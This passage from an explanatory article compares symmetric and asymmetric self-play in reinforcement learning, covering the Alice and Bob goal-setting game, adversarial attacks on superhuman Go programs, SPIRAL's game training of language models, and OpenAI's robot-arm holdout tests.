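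DeepMind's AlphaStar, also in 2019, reached a rating above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players of StarCraft II. It began by imitating human games and then trained in a league of many agents. Some of these were "exploiters", trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents, which were the only ones DeepMind wanted at the end. This division of roles brings AlphaStar part of the way to asymmetric self-play, even though the game itself is symmetric.

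The table compares the two methods in their basic forms.

| | Symmetric self-play | Asymmetric self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Both players try to win the same game | One agent sets tasks and the other tries to complete them |
| Rewards | Win, draw or loss under the rules of the game | The task-solver earns more by succeeding, the task-setter when the solver struggles |
| Source of tasks | The opponent's moves | The task-setter's choices |
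| What people supply | A game whose rules name a winner | An environment, and a test of whether the solver succeeded |
| What researchers keep | A policy that can play either side | The task-solver |
| Measure of success | Strength in one game, against people, other programs and older versions | Success on many single-agent tasks from outside the game |

### Is the asymmetric game still zero-sum?

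Alice gains when Bob struggles, so the game looks zero-sum. Under the time-based reward it is not. When Bob is slower than Alice, the two rewards add up to

R_A + R_B = γ(t_B − t_A) − γ·t_B = −γ·t_A.

When Bob is at least as fast as Alice, she gets nothing and the sum is just his reward, −γ·t_B. One formula covers both cases:

R_A + R_B = −γ·min(t_A, t_B).

Once Bob has taken as many steps as Alice did, their interests are directly opposed, because each further step lowers his reward by γ and raises hers by the same amount. But Alice chooses how long her turn lasts, so she can change the sum of their rewards. With γ at 0.033, as in the earlier example, if Alice takes ten steps and Bob takes 12, she gets 0.066 and he gets −0.396. If she takes four steps and Bob takes ten, she gets 0.198 and he gets −0.330. Both do better in the second episode, which is impossible in a zero-sum game.

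The equilibria differ in the same way. In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a player the same expected reward. The Alice and Bob game is at an equilibrium whenever Bob takes the shortest route in every task, whatever tasks Alice sets, so his equilibrium reward depends on her choice. He gets −0.033 if she always stops one step away and −0.330 if she always stops ten steps away.

The original reward is not zero-sum because it includes a penalty for Alice's own time, which steers her toward short tasks. The later success-or-failure reward has no such penalty and is much closer to zero-sum. If Alice gets 1 when Bob fails and Bob gets 1 when he succeeds, their rewards always sum to 1, and subtracting a half from each makes the sum zero without changing the incentives. In the robot-arm study, the rewards also included smaller terms, such as one for whether Alice's goal was valid, so only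 the main terms sum to a constant. This version is still not symmetric, because Alice and Bob do different jobs and could not simply swap places.

### What the board games get from their structure

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, an average result that each side can guarantee regardless of what the other does. In a symmetric game, that value is zero, because if one player had a strategy that guaranteed a positive average, the other could use it too, and they can't both come out ahead. An equilibrium policy in such a game therefore at least breaks even on average against any opponent, including those it never met in training, which is a strong reason to look for one by self-play.

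Self-play does not automatically find it, though. Suppose each new policy in rock-paper-scissors learns to beat the latest one. Paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper, rock replaces scissors, and the cycle repeats forever. Each policy wins every game against the one before it, but the policies make no progress. Zhang and colleagues call such games non-transitive, because A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C.

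One solution is for each player to respond to the opponent's average play so far, which is called fictitious play. The mathematician Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in finite two-player zero-sum games, the players' average behavior then approaches an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, each move's share of a player's total approaches a third. Training an agent against past versions of itself, as was done with OpenAI Five, roughly approximates fictitious play.

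Outside zero-sum games, fictitious play may fail to converge even in this averaged sense, as DiGiovanni and Zell (2021) note in *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*. Even if the players reach an equilibrium, it may be a poor one. In the survey's Stag Hunt example, two players each choose to hunt a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or a rabbit, which either can catch alone. Both hunting rabbits is an equilibrium, but it gives them only a fraction of the reward they could get from the stag.

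The convergence result requires a zero-sum game but not a symmetric one, so it also covers the success-or-failure version of the Alice and Bob game if both agents choose from a finite set of policies and reply as the theorem requires. In practice the theorem is only a loose guide to either method, because it describes exact best replies and averages over all of training, whereas real systems make small changes to neural networks and usually keep a late version.

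In symmetric self-play, two equal players each win half the time, so the results keep varying, and policy gradient needs that variation. If a player succeeds with probability p and gets a reward of 1 or 0, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.05 when p is 0.95. Nothing in the Alice and Bob game holds Bob's success rate near a half. As he approaches perfection, almost every episode gives the same result, and both agents have less and less to learn from.

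Symmetry also makes progress easy to measure, because researchers can play a new policy against an old one. DeepMind replaced its best AlphaGo Zero network only when a new one won at least 55 per cent of 400 games against it. The KataGo training site has ranked 958 networks using more than two million rating games. According to the site, its ratings may be mildly inflated because the networks play only each other, and the rating games use a variety of opponents to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects.

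Bob's record against Alice is much less informative. If he completes half her tasks in the first week and half in the tenth, he may have improved a lot or not at all, because the tasks have changed. Testing him on tasks set by an earlier version of Alice would help, but it wouldn't measure how well he does on tasks that no version of Alice has set. Research on asymmetric self-play therefore relies on target tasks and holdout tasks.

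### Superhuman programs that lose to strange play

In Go, too, a highly rated program had a weakness that its rating didn't reflect. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacker is not a strong Go player in general. It wins by steering the game toward a position in which a group of KataGo's stones forms a ring, and KataGo misjudges the danger until it is too late to save the group. Human experts have learned to use this attack without a computer's help. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack also works on five other superhuman programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

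The attacker's training partly resembles asymmetric self-play. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and was trained only to produce positions that this opponent could not handle. Ordinary self-play had produced millions of games without exposing the weakness, because both sides shared it.

Researchers have since tried hard to repair it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and beat all of them:

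- **Training on ring positions.** From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08 per cent, from hand-written positions based on the attack. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker. A newly trained attacker still won 56 per cent of games against the network of May 2024, even with a very deep search of 65,536 steps per move. Another found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and won 91 per cent against the network of December 2023 at a shallower setting.
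- **Alternating attack and defence.** The researchers trained an attacker, then a defender against it, for nine rounds. The last defender could beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. A fresh attacker then won 81 per cent of games against it at 512 search steps per move, after using less than 5 per cent as much computing power as the defender's training.
- **Changing the network.** KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. The researchers trained a Go program around a transformer instead, and ring attacks beat that too.

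With the type of network ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play itself a likely cause. An opponent that is equally strong and reasons the same way may not push a program to explore enough. KataGo's developer gives a similar explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about this research. Rings are rare in self-play, and they vary widely in size, in the space inside and in the state of the surrounding groups. What the network learns about ordinary groups does not carry over well enough for it to handle them.

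In the interview Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu said that the added examples have taught KataGo to correctly judge the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". KataGo's main training run switched to transformer networks in August 2026. These networks are stronger in normal play, but the 2024 result gives little reason to expect that they will remove the weakness.

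This problem is similar to that of the tasks Alice neglects, since in both cases the learner can be weak in situations its partner rarely creates. An equilibrium policy for Go would not have such weaknesses, but real training stops well short of equilibrium. The nine rounds of attack and defence also suggest that a partner dedicated to finding weaknesses helps but is not guaranteed to find them all.

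### Symmetric games that improved a model's mathematics

Symmetric self-play can improve skills beyond the game being played, so breadth does not clearly distinguish asymmetric self-play from it. A network that AlphaZero trained for chess outputs only chess moves. But in *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three small symmetric or nearly symmetric games, and the models got better at mathematics and science questions that the training never included.

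The games were tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a miniature poker) and a simple negotiation. One model plays both sides and is instructed which player it is on each turn. It writes out its reasoning and then a move. The winner gets 1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. Because one side of a game may be easier to play than the other, SPIRAL keeps a separate running average of the reward for each role in each game and compares each result with that average. Without this correction, one model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on general reasoning fell from 44 to 40 per cent.

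Liu and colleagues tested the models on eight benchmarks. For comparison, they trained models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The figures are average percentage scores.

| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
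| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The smallest Qwen model gained 10.5 points, which is a lot for a training set with no mathematics problems. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised its average to 43.4, so the other two games added little.

The choice of opponent seems to affect how much the learner improves. Its performance collapsed when it trained against random players. When it trained against a fixed model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its performance improved at first and then levelled off. Its win rate against Gemini rose from zero to 62.5 per cent, whereas in self-play its win rate against its own version from 16 steps earlier stayed between 50 and 53 per cent. Self-play kept the contest balanced, which supports the claim that a steadily improving opponent is a useful curriculum.

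It's less clear what the models learned. Liu and colleagues used another model, GPT-4.1, to look for habits of reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case reasoning appeared in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78 per cent of the games but only 28 per cent of the solutions. These figures are consistent with habits moving from games to mathematics, but they can't show that the games created the habits. All these models had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, and the new training may mostly have made them use skills they already had. The table gives some support to this reading. The three base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, gained between 8 and 10.5 points, while the two that had received further training gained 2.0 and 1.4. For the smallest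 Qwen model, imitation without self-play produced more than half of the improvement.

Later work has raised doubts about how much of the gain comes from the games and the reward. *Stratagem* (2026), which builds on SPIRAL, argues that a reward for winning cannot distinguish transferable reasoning from tricks that work only in one game. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) examined asymmetric self-play in a model that writes and solves its own coding problems, and found that the trained model did no better than its base model when both had many attempts at each question. That experiment did not include SPIRAL, but applying the same test to it would help to distinguish new abilities from more reliable use of old ones.

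*GameSmith* (2026) ran SPIRAL's recipe on a version of Qwen3-4B-Base that had first learned from a stronger model's games. Self-play raised its average over 13 benchmarks by 1.9 points, from 60.6 to 62.5. This doesn't contradict SPIRAL's original gain of 10.5 points, because the starting point and benchmarks were different, but it suggests that self-play adds less once a model has already learned from good examples. The choice of games also mattered. When the stronger model played a large collection of synthesised games instead of SPIRAL's three, learning from its play raised scores by a further 1.9 to 5.2 points, depending on the model. Self-play on the new games then raised the Qwen model's average from 62.5 to 64.9 with a revised learning rule, but only to 62.7 with SPIRAL's.

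## Did the early experiments show faster learning on a separate task?

The early experiments showed faster learning on a separate task if only rewarded episodes are counted. Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested the Alice and Bob game in five environments, with ten runs per setting. In each environment, Bob learned the target task faster than an agent trained on it with plain policy gradient. His lead was smaller or absent against agents that earned a bonus for exploring. In four of the five tests, the speed comparison excluded all the time Bob spent playing the game.

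### The hallway

In the 25-position hallway, the target task is to walk from one randomly chosen position to another and stop there. Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared four agents:

- One agent trained on the target task by plain policy gradient.
- Another did the same but also earned an exploration bonus of α/√N at each position, where N is the number of times it had been there. Rarely visited positions therefore paid more. The researchers tried 11 values of α and kept the one with the most successes after 200,000 episodes.
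- A Bob played the reverse game with an Alice who learned.
- Another Bob played it with an Alice who moved left or right at random until her time ran out.

Plain policy gradient improved slowly. When Alice was also learning, she set Bob easy tasks at first and harder ones later, and Bob eventually performed as well as the agent with the exploration bonus. The researchers saw similar patterns over a wide range of learning rates.

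The random Alice gave Bob some useful practice at the very beginning, but she held him back later because she never set him a long walk. Thirty random steps end about four positions from the start on average, while two random positions in the hallway are between eight and nine apart on average. Much of the target task therefore required longer walks than this Bob had practised.

The graph for this experiment includes the self-play games in its count of training episodes, so the comparison with the exploration bonus is fair. But the target task is nearly the same as the game, so the hallway experiment gives little evidence about whether self-play speeds up learning on a separate task.

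### The maze and its curriculum

The maze is a better test because its target task includes a flag that Bob never encounters in the game. The agent loses 0.1 points per step until it reaches the flag or uses up its 80 steps. An agent that fails scores −8, and one that reaches the flag in 20 steps scores about −2. When half of the games began with the light off, a Bob who played the repeat game learned much faster than an agent trained only on the target task, and faster than a Bob whose Alice acted at random.

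Sukhbaatar and colleagues examined one training run to see what Alice was teaching. At first she touched no objects. Then she began to use one, such as the light switch. One-object tasks later became less common as she moved on to two objects and eventually three. She also took more and more steps before handing over to Bob. The random Alice never used more than one object in an episode, and she used one much less often.

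This is good evidence that the game can produce a curriculum without anyone writing it, but weaker evidence that the order of the tasks helped Bob. The learning Alice set her tasks in a sensible order, but she also set tasks that the random Alice never reached, and either difference could explain why her Bob learned faster. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by giving a third Bob the learning Alice's tasks in shuffled order, but they did not.

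### When the game resembles the target task

The target task always begins in the dark. Sukhbaatar and colleagues varied the share of self-play episodes that began in the dark, from 10 to 90 per cent, to test how closely Bob's practice had to resemble the target task.

The effect depends on which game the agents play. In the reverse game, if the light usually starts on, Alice learns to turn it off and Bob has to turn it back on, as he must in the target task. If the light usually starts off, Bob learns to leave it off, which makes the target task especially hard for him.

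The opposite is true in the repeat game, because Bob starts where Alice started. He has to start in the dark to practise finding the light switch. If the light is already on, he can go straight to the key switch.

The results followed this reasoning. The repeat game did better than the reverse game when half of the episodes began in the dark. When only 30 per cent did, the reverse game worked well and the repeat game did poorly. Across the whole range, Bob needed far fewer target-task episodes when the game resembled the target task, and this advantage shrank as the game became biased against the target task.

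The researchers measured this advantage by the reduction in target-task episodes needed to score above −2. They gave any run that never reached −2 a speed-up factor of one, the same as a run that learned at the ordinary speed. Their graph therefore shows where the benefit disappears, but it probably understates the harm a badly matched game can do.

This test also qualifies the claim that nobody has to design the practice. Alice chose the tasks, but the researchers chose how often the light was off, which largely determined whether her tasks were useful. In their slides, Sukhbaatar and colleagues state the assumption that the game's tasks are close to the target task.

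### Three harder environments

In the Mountain Car task, the car gets a reward of 1 for climbing out of the valley and nothing otherwise, with up to 500 steps per episode. Plain policy gradient never solved this task, but Bob did after practising in the repeat game, where he had to match both the position and the speed of Alice's car. The target task mostly requires gaining speed.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared Bob with two leading exploration methods. VIME rewards an agent for actions that improve its model of how the environment behaves. SimHash groups similar states together and rewards the agent for visiting groups it has seldom seen. Bob performed about as well as both. The researchers took the VIME and SimHash curves from an earlier paper and did not run the methods themselves.

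In the SwimmerGather task, a swimming worm gains 1 point for each green apple it eats and loses 1 for each red bomb it touches. Plain policy gradient scored zero. With self-play added, the worm began to earn reward significantly earlier than with VIME or SimHash, though its final score was similar to SimHash's. Self-play also helped when the researchers replaced plain policy gradient with TRPO, which limits how far each update can change the policy.

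The comparison with the VIME and SimHash papers is not exact, because Sukhbaatar and colleagues let their worm choose a new action every 150 frames, whereas those papers used 50. Episodes covered about the same simulated time, but the worm made 166 decisions in each instead of about 500, which may have made exploration easier. Longer actions alone were presumably not enough, since plain policy gradient still failed.

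In the StarCraft task, the agent has no enemy and starts with four workers and a command center. Each episode lasts 200 steps, a little over three minutes of play, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for each marine it has at the end. To make marines, it must mine minerals, save enough to build a barracks, and train marines there. It can also train more workers, which speeds up mining but uses minerals that could have gone toward the barracks.

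Self-play showed its clearest advantage in this environment. Bob learned much faster than an agent trained by plain policy gradient and finished with a higher score than an agent with a count-based exploration bonus. Bob stayed ahead when the researchers lengthened the episode to 300 steps, which leaves time to make more than six marines if the agent also builds a supply depot.

The game was also very close to the target task. Because Bob had to match Alice's totals of ore and units, he practised making marines whenever she made them. The exploration bonus used the same totals to determine which states were new, so both methods benefited from the researchers' choice of what to count. Bob probably did better because the bonus rewards an agent for reaching unusual totals, whereas the game also rewards Bob for reaching them quickly.

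### The cost of the free episodes

The table shows how many uncounted games Bob played for each target-task episode outside the hallway.

| Environment | Target-task share of episodes | Games per target-task episode | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 20% | 4 | Faster than the target task alone or a random Alice |
| Mountain Car | 1% | 99 | About level with VIME and SimHash |
| Swimming worm | 10% | 9 | Earlier reward than VIME and SimHash, final score similar to SimHash |
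| StarCraft | 10% | 9 | Faster learning and a higher final score than with a count-based bonus |

(The final paper lists these percentages under the label "self-play percentage", which is almost certainly a mistake, because the first version of the paper and the slides both give 20 per cent as the target task's share. In the TRPO experiment, the target task supplied 25 per cent of the steps and the game 75 per cent.)

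If all episodes were equally long, Bob would save experience overall only if he needed less than a fifth as many target-task episodes as an agent without self-play in the maze, and less than a hundredth as many in Mountain Car. Each point on the Mountain Car graph represents 5,000 steps of the target task. If every episode ran to its limit, Bob would also have taken about 495,000 self-play steps over the same period, which are not shown on the graph. VIME and SimHash took no such extra steps.

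The researchers leave the self-play games out of their episode counts because the games use no outside reward, but an exploration bonus doesn't need outside reward either. An agent could spend 99 episodes visiting unfamiliar states for the bonus alone, then one episode on the target task, and by the same rule only the last episode would count. The graphs therefore show that self-play can replace a large amount of rewarded experience with unrewarded experience, which is useful where reward is harder to obtain than experience, but they don't show that it explores more efficiently than VIME or SimHash.

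On Mountain Car and the worm task, plain policy gradient failed to learn at all. Self-play clearly helped there, although the experiments don't show whether plain policy gradient would have succeeded with as many total steps as Bob had.

### Tests by other groups

Other researchers found smaller benefits, or none. Sodhani and Pahuja rebuilt the method for an eight-by-eight maze and averaged five runs. After 300,000 episodes, the agent with ordinary self-play scored −3.69, compared with −3.86 for the agent without it. This small lead had disappeared by 600,000 episodes, when the scores were −2.80 and −2.78, but after 700,000 the self-play agent was slightly ahead again, at −2.56 to −2.67. However, their Bob had much less self-play practice, because they trained on one batch of self-play games for every four batches of the target task, roughly the reverse of the ratio in the original experiments.

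The early experiments also included Acrobot, in which an agent must swing up a two-part pendulum. Self-play raised the best average score from −798 to −612, but the agents trained with and without it both later fell to −1,000, the lowest possible score, by 50,000 episodes.

*Learning with AMIGo* (Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2020) tested the original researchers' code for the reverse game on six grid-world tasks with keys, doors and obstacles. The code scored zero on all six, while two exploration-bonus methods scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on the three easier ones.

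### Giving Bob a manager

The original method filled Bob's goal input with zeros during the target task, which wasted some of his practice at reaching goals. In their 2018 follow-up on goal embeddings, Sukhbaatar and colleagues added a second policy, Charlie, that gives Bob a series of short goals during the target task. This is called hierarchical reinforcement learning, because a high-level policy decides what to do next and a low-level policy carries it out.

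In the first of two training stages, Alice and Bob play the repeat game without any outside reward. Bob's network has an encoder, φ, that compresses the target state s* into a short list of numbers called a goal embedding. The rest of the network chooses actions from the current state and that embedding. For a maze, the embedding has three numbers and depends only on the target, g = φ(s*). For the simulated ant, it has two numbers and is the difference between the encoded target and the encoded current state, g = φ(s*) − φ(s_t).

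Bob also learns by imitation, which he did not do in the original game. Alice has just shown one way to reach the goal, so an extra term in Bob's training makes him more likely to choose the actions she took. This term has a small weight of 0.03.

Charlie then takes Alice's place. Charlie takes the current state as input and outputs a goal embedding directly, without having to describe a complete target state. Bob pursues that goal for a fixed number of steps, and then Charlie chooses another. Reward from the target task trains Charlie and continues to train Bob.

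The researchers tested this on two target tasks, with five runs each. In KeyDoor, the agent has 40 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a treasure in the next room, and gets a reward of 1 only if it succeeds. Alice's tasks again became more complex during the game. At first she only moved around, then she started picking up the key, and gradually went through the door more often. The embeddings for one maze formed two separate sheets, one for states with the door locked and one for states with it unlocked, although nobody had told Bob that the door mattered. Each sheet preserved the layout of the rooms. With Charlie choosing goals, the agent did much better than plain policy gradient, and better than the original form of self-play.

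AntGather is harder. The agent controls an ant with eight joints and has 1,000 steps to collect green objects, which earn it 1 point each, and avoid red ones, which lose it 1 point each. If the ant jumps too high, the agent loses 10 points and the episode ends, so it can easily learn to stand still. Plain policy gradient, PPO (a widely used learning algorithm) and the original self-play method all failed to earn a positive reward. The agent with Charlie averaged about 0.5, a low score equal to one extra green object every two episodes.

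The original self-play agent had almost as many practice steps, so practice alone does not explain the result. Charlie made the problem much shorter by setting goals that each lasted 50 steps. He made only 20 choices in an episode, while the other agents chose joint movements 1,000 times. The experiment does not show how much Alice contributed, because the researchers did not test Charlie with a Bob who had practised on randomly chosen goals.

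The follow-up's graphs also leave out the practice steps. Another reason Sukhbaatar and colleagues give is that one trained Bob could be reused for several target tasks, which would then share his practice steps. This is sensible, but they used each Bob for only one target task, so they did not measure how many steps reuse would save.

Both papers tested whether practice speeds up learning of a task the researchers had chosen beforehand. Neither measured zero-shot generalisation to a set of holdout tasks. The closest result was that the ant kept walking well beyond the distances it had practised, which the researchers took as a sign of generalisation "in some degree".

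## Can a solver trained this way handle tasks and objects it has never seen?

In simulation, a solver trained this way can often handle new tasks, as long as they take place in the same setting as the training. Most of the evidence comes from a 2021 robot-arm study by Plappert and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained Bob only on goals that Alice set, then tested him on hand-designed holdout tasks. As far as they knew, nobody had run such a test before on a solver trained purely by asymmetric self-play.

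In the simulation, a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper moves loose objects on a table. In every task, Bob has to rearrange the objects until each one matches a given position and orientation. The goal for a tower, for example, has one block on top of another. Bob's inputs include the exact position, rotation and velocity of every object, and where each should end up. An object counts as placed when its centre is within 4 centimetres of the target and its rotation is within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees).

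### The five-goal game

Alice and Bob start with separate copies of the same table. Alice controls the arm for a fixed number of steps (100 in the small experiments and 250 in the large one), and the arrangement she leaves becomes Bob's goal. If no object has moved, or if one has fallen off the table, the goal is invalid and the episode ends. Without the requirement that an object move, Alice could set goals that Bob meets by doing nothing.

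If the goal is valid, Bob tries to reproduce it. Alice then sets another, up to five per episode, and each can build on the last. To make a tower of three blocks, she might stack two in one turn and add the third in the next. If Bob fails at a goal, he makes no more attempts in that episode. Alice continues to set goals, and each one counts as another failure for Bob.

Alice earns 1 point for a valid goal and another 5 if Bob fails at it. She loses 3 points if an object ends up outside the zone that the gripper can reach and the camera can see. Her reward for one goal is therefore:

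| Alice's goal | Bob fails | Bob succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, inside the zone | 6 | 1 |
| Valid, outside the zone | 3 | −2 |
| Invalid | 0 | 0 |

Bob earns 1 point for each object he puts in place, loses that point if he moves the object away again, and earns 5 more when all the objects are in place. Plappert and colleagues call these rewards sparse, although with several objects Bob gets some credit for partial progress.

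Because Bob's first failure counts against him for the rest of the episode, Alice gains most by defeating him early. If she sets five valid goals inside the zone and later rewards aren't discounted, she earns 5 × 6 = 30 points when Bob fails at the first goal, 4 + 6 = 10 when he solves four and fails at the fifth, and 5 when he solves them all.

Plappert and colleagues also trained with the original time-based reward, leaving everything else the same, and got very similar performance. The simpler success-or-failure rule has since spread beyond robotics. For example, *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) adapts it to a pair of language models.

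### Learning from Alice's demonstrations

Bob also learns by imitating Alice, as he did in the 2018 version of the game. Plappert and colleagues developed this into a method they call Alice Behavioral Cloning.

Alice's policy doesn't take a goal as input, so her recording contains only states and actions. The program adds her final arrangement to every step as the goal. Each step then consists of a state, a goal and an action, just like Bob's own experience.

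Alice may have reached that arrangement by accident, after a lot of useless movement. If Bob can already reach it, her route might be worse than his, so the program uses her recording only when Bob has failed. In the pseudocode, failures include goals he never attempted because he had failed earlier in the episode.

Bob's training minimises a combined loss:

L = L_RL + β·L_ABC, with β = 0.5

L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss, and L_ABC is the imitation loss:

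L_ABC = −E[clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)], with ε = 0.2

r = π_B(a | s, g; θ) / π_B(a | s, g; θ_old)

Here E is an average over the recorded steps. The ratio r is the probability that Bob's updated policy (θ) gives to Alice's action, divided by the probability that his policy gave it when the program collected the data (θ_old). Making Alice's action more likely raises r and lowers the loss. Once r passes 1.2, the clip holds the value at 1.2, so raising r further no longer lowers the loss.

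For example, if Bob has a 10 per cent chance of choosing Alice's action, the imitation loss pushes that chance toward 12 per cent and then stops until the next round of data. At that rate, the chance of choosing an action would take about 22 rounds to rise from 1 to 50 per cent. The researchers added the clip because imitation sometimes changed Bob's policy so abruptly that training became unstable.

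### Blocks, and agents that trained on the test itself

The first experiments used one or two blocks and tested Bob on four holdout tasks: pushing blocks to given places, flipping them so that the right letter was on each face, lifting one into the air, and stacking two in the right order at a given spot.

For comparison, Plappert and colleagues trained four other agents directly on a mixture of these tasks. Three of these agents had a hand-designed curriculum, which made the tasks harder whenever the agent's score passed a threshold.

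- **No curriculum.** Half the goals were pushing or flipping, 35 per cent were lifting and 15 per cent were stacking. The agent learned nothing.
- **Growing distance.** Goals began close to where the blocks already were, with loose requirements for rotation, and gradually became stricter. The agent learned to push and flip a single block.
- **Changing mixture.** Lifting and stacking goals were absent at first and became more common. The agent acquired no skill.
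- **Everything together.** This curriculum combined the previous two and also raised the height of the lifting goals gradually. The agent still could not lift or stack.

Bob learned to do all four tasks, although nobody had included them in his training. The other agents, by contrast, had practised the tasks they were tested on. Plappert and colleagues say they spent a decent amount of time trying to improve the hand-designed curricula. They also note that the tasks were easier on a smaller table when rotation didn't matter, so the other agents' failures may partly reflect how hard this version was.

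The comparison has a serious weakness, though, because Bob had demonstrations that the other four agents lacked. An agent that has never lifted a block gets no reward for lifting, whereas Bob could copy Alice as soon as she lifted one. The experiment doesn't show whether one of the hand-designed curricula would have worked with demonstrations.

Plappert and colleagues also checked whether the two agents were improving, which is hard to tell from Bob's success rate against the current Alice. They trained the agents with two blocks, saved both at several stages, and paired every saved Alice with every saved Bob. A given Bob solved fewer of the goals set by later Alices, and later Bobs solved more of a given Alice's goals. Alice also found goals that the researchers had not thought of, such as lifting several blocks at once or building a tower and steadying it with the arm, and Bob eventually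 learned to reach them.

### Up to ten objects

In the larger experiment, the table held up to ten objects of varying sizes from ShapeNet, a library of three-dimensional models. The policies also received camera images so that they could take account of shape. None of the test objects, including the plain blocks, appeared in training.

The larger experiment used 256 graphics processors for each policy and 16,704 ordinary processors to run the simulations, compared with one graphics processor for each policy and 1,856 ordinary processors in the block experiments.

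Each success rate below comes from 100 trials. The household objects belong to a standard set for robotics research known as YCB.

| Holdout task | Number of objects | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Push blocks | 1 / 3 / 5 / 8 | 100 / 99 / 97 / 96 |
| Push blocks and lift one | 1 / 3 | 100 / 99 |
| Stack blocks | 2 / 3 / 4 | 100 / 66 / 0 |
| Push household objects | 1 / 3 / 5 / 8 | 98 / 93 / 84 / 47 |
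| Push household objects and lift one | 1 / 3 | 82 / 64 |
| Set a table with a plate and cutlery | 5 | 100 |
| Arrange a tangram puzzle into a square | 7 | 99 |
| Stand dominoes up in a curve | 5 | 96 |
| Place chess pieces beside a board | 4 | 94 |
| Trap two balls between four cylinders | 6 | 28 |
| Build a rainbow from nested arches | 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 / 6 | 76 / 52 / 23 / 19 / 9 |

Bob did very well when he could place each object more or less separately, even if the objects were new to him. He did worse when objects rolled, fitted inside one another or had to be placed in a particular order. He could always stack two blocks but never four.

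Crowding also seems to matter. Bob pushed a single household object into place 98 per cent of the time. If eight objects were eight independent problems of that difficulty, he would place them all about 85 per cent of the time (0.98⁸), but he did so only 47 per cent of the time. He placed eight plain blocks 96 per cent of the time, so the number of objects can't be the whole explanation. Awkwardly shaped objects probably get in each other's way more than blocks do.

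The best scores need qualification. The table setting, the tangram, the chess pieces, the balls and the rainbows each had a single fixed target arrangement, and only the starting positions varied. A score of 99 per cent on the tangram therefore means Bob could nearly always make one particular square, not that he could solve tangrams in general. He also received the target position of every piece, so he did not have to work out where the pieces went.

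The test objects were certainly new, but some of the goals may not have been. Although the researchers never put the holdout goals into training, nothing stopped Alice from setting similar ones. She must often have pushed a few objects around the table, so success at pushing shows mainly that Bob could apply a familiar skill to unfamiliar objects. She is much less likely to have set out a complete tangram.

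All the tests used the same simulated table, arm and form of goal, so they don't show that Bob could open a drawer or pour water. The same researchers designed the training and the test tasks, although they built the tests to cover distinct skills and reported failures as well as successes.

### Which parts of the method mattered

Plappert and colleagues repeated the block experiment four times, each time leaving out one component.

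| Component left out | Result on the holdout tasks |
|---|---|
| Learning from demonstrations | Bob solved none of them |
| The clip on imitation | Slightly slower learning of lifting and stacking, and some instability |
| The rule of copying Alice only when Bob fails | Noticeable instability on flipping |
| Five goals per episode (one instead) | Much slower and less stable learning |

When Bob trained by competing with Alice without demonstrations, he could not do any of the holdout tasks. Because his rewards depended only on success or failure, he still had the familiar problem of never starting to learn, even though Alice was supposed to begin with easy goals.

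Competition may still matter, because the demonstrations come from Alice. If she only nudged blocks around, Bob could not learn to lift by copying her. Her reward for defeating him may have led her to lift and stack. But the researchers did not test an Alice who moved at random, or one whose policy stayed fixed, with Bob copying her in the same way. The study therefore supports the combination of competition, demonstrations and several goals per episode, but can't show how much of the result is due to competition.

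Bob's network has a memory, which may explain the five-goal result. Some facts, such as how the objects slide, stay the same throughout an episode, so he can learn them while working on the first goal and use them on the next. The two scores are not strictly comparable, though, because the test for the one-goal version required only one success per episode.

### A test that went badly

In *It Takes Four to Tango*, a group at Berkeley and UCLA rebuilt the method, including the demonstrations, and compared it with several other ways of choosing goals in five environments, including a point moving among walls, a simulated walker and an arm tossing a ball. They tested each solver on goals drawn from a wider range than they had set for training. The walker, for instance, trained on goals up to 10 units away and was tested on goals 10 to 20 units away.

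Asymmetric self-play did poorly. Training on random goals worked well in the navigation and arm tasks, but less well for walking and tossing, where some goals are much harder than others. The researchers' method, which uses two solvers and two goal generators, generally matched or beat all the others.

They traced part of the problem to the success-or-failure reward. When Alice earned 1 point when Bob failed and nothing otherwise, her goals in the point environment converged on a single corner. Bob learned to reach that corner but did badly on other goals. Alice's goals became more varied after they changed her reward to the negative of Bob's at every step. In most environments, Bob's reward depended on his distance from the goal. They also gave Bob a more efficient learning algorithm. The poor results in their main comparison come from this improved version.

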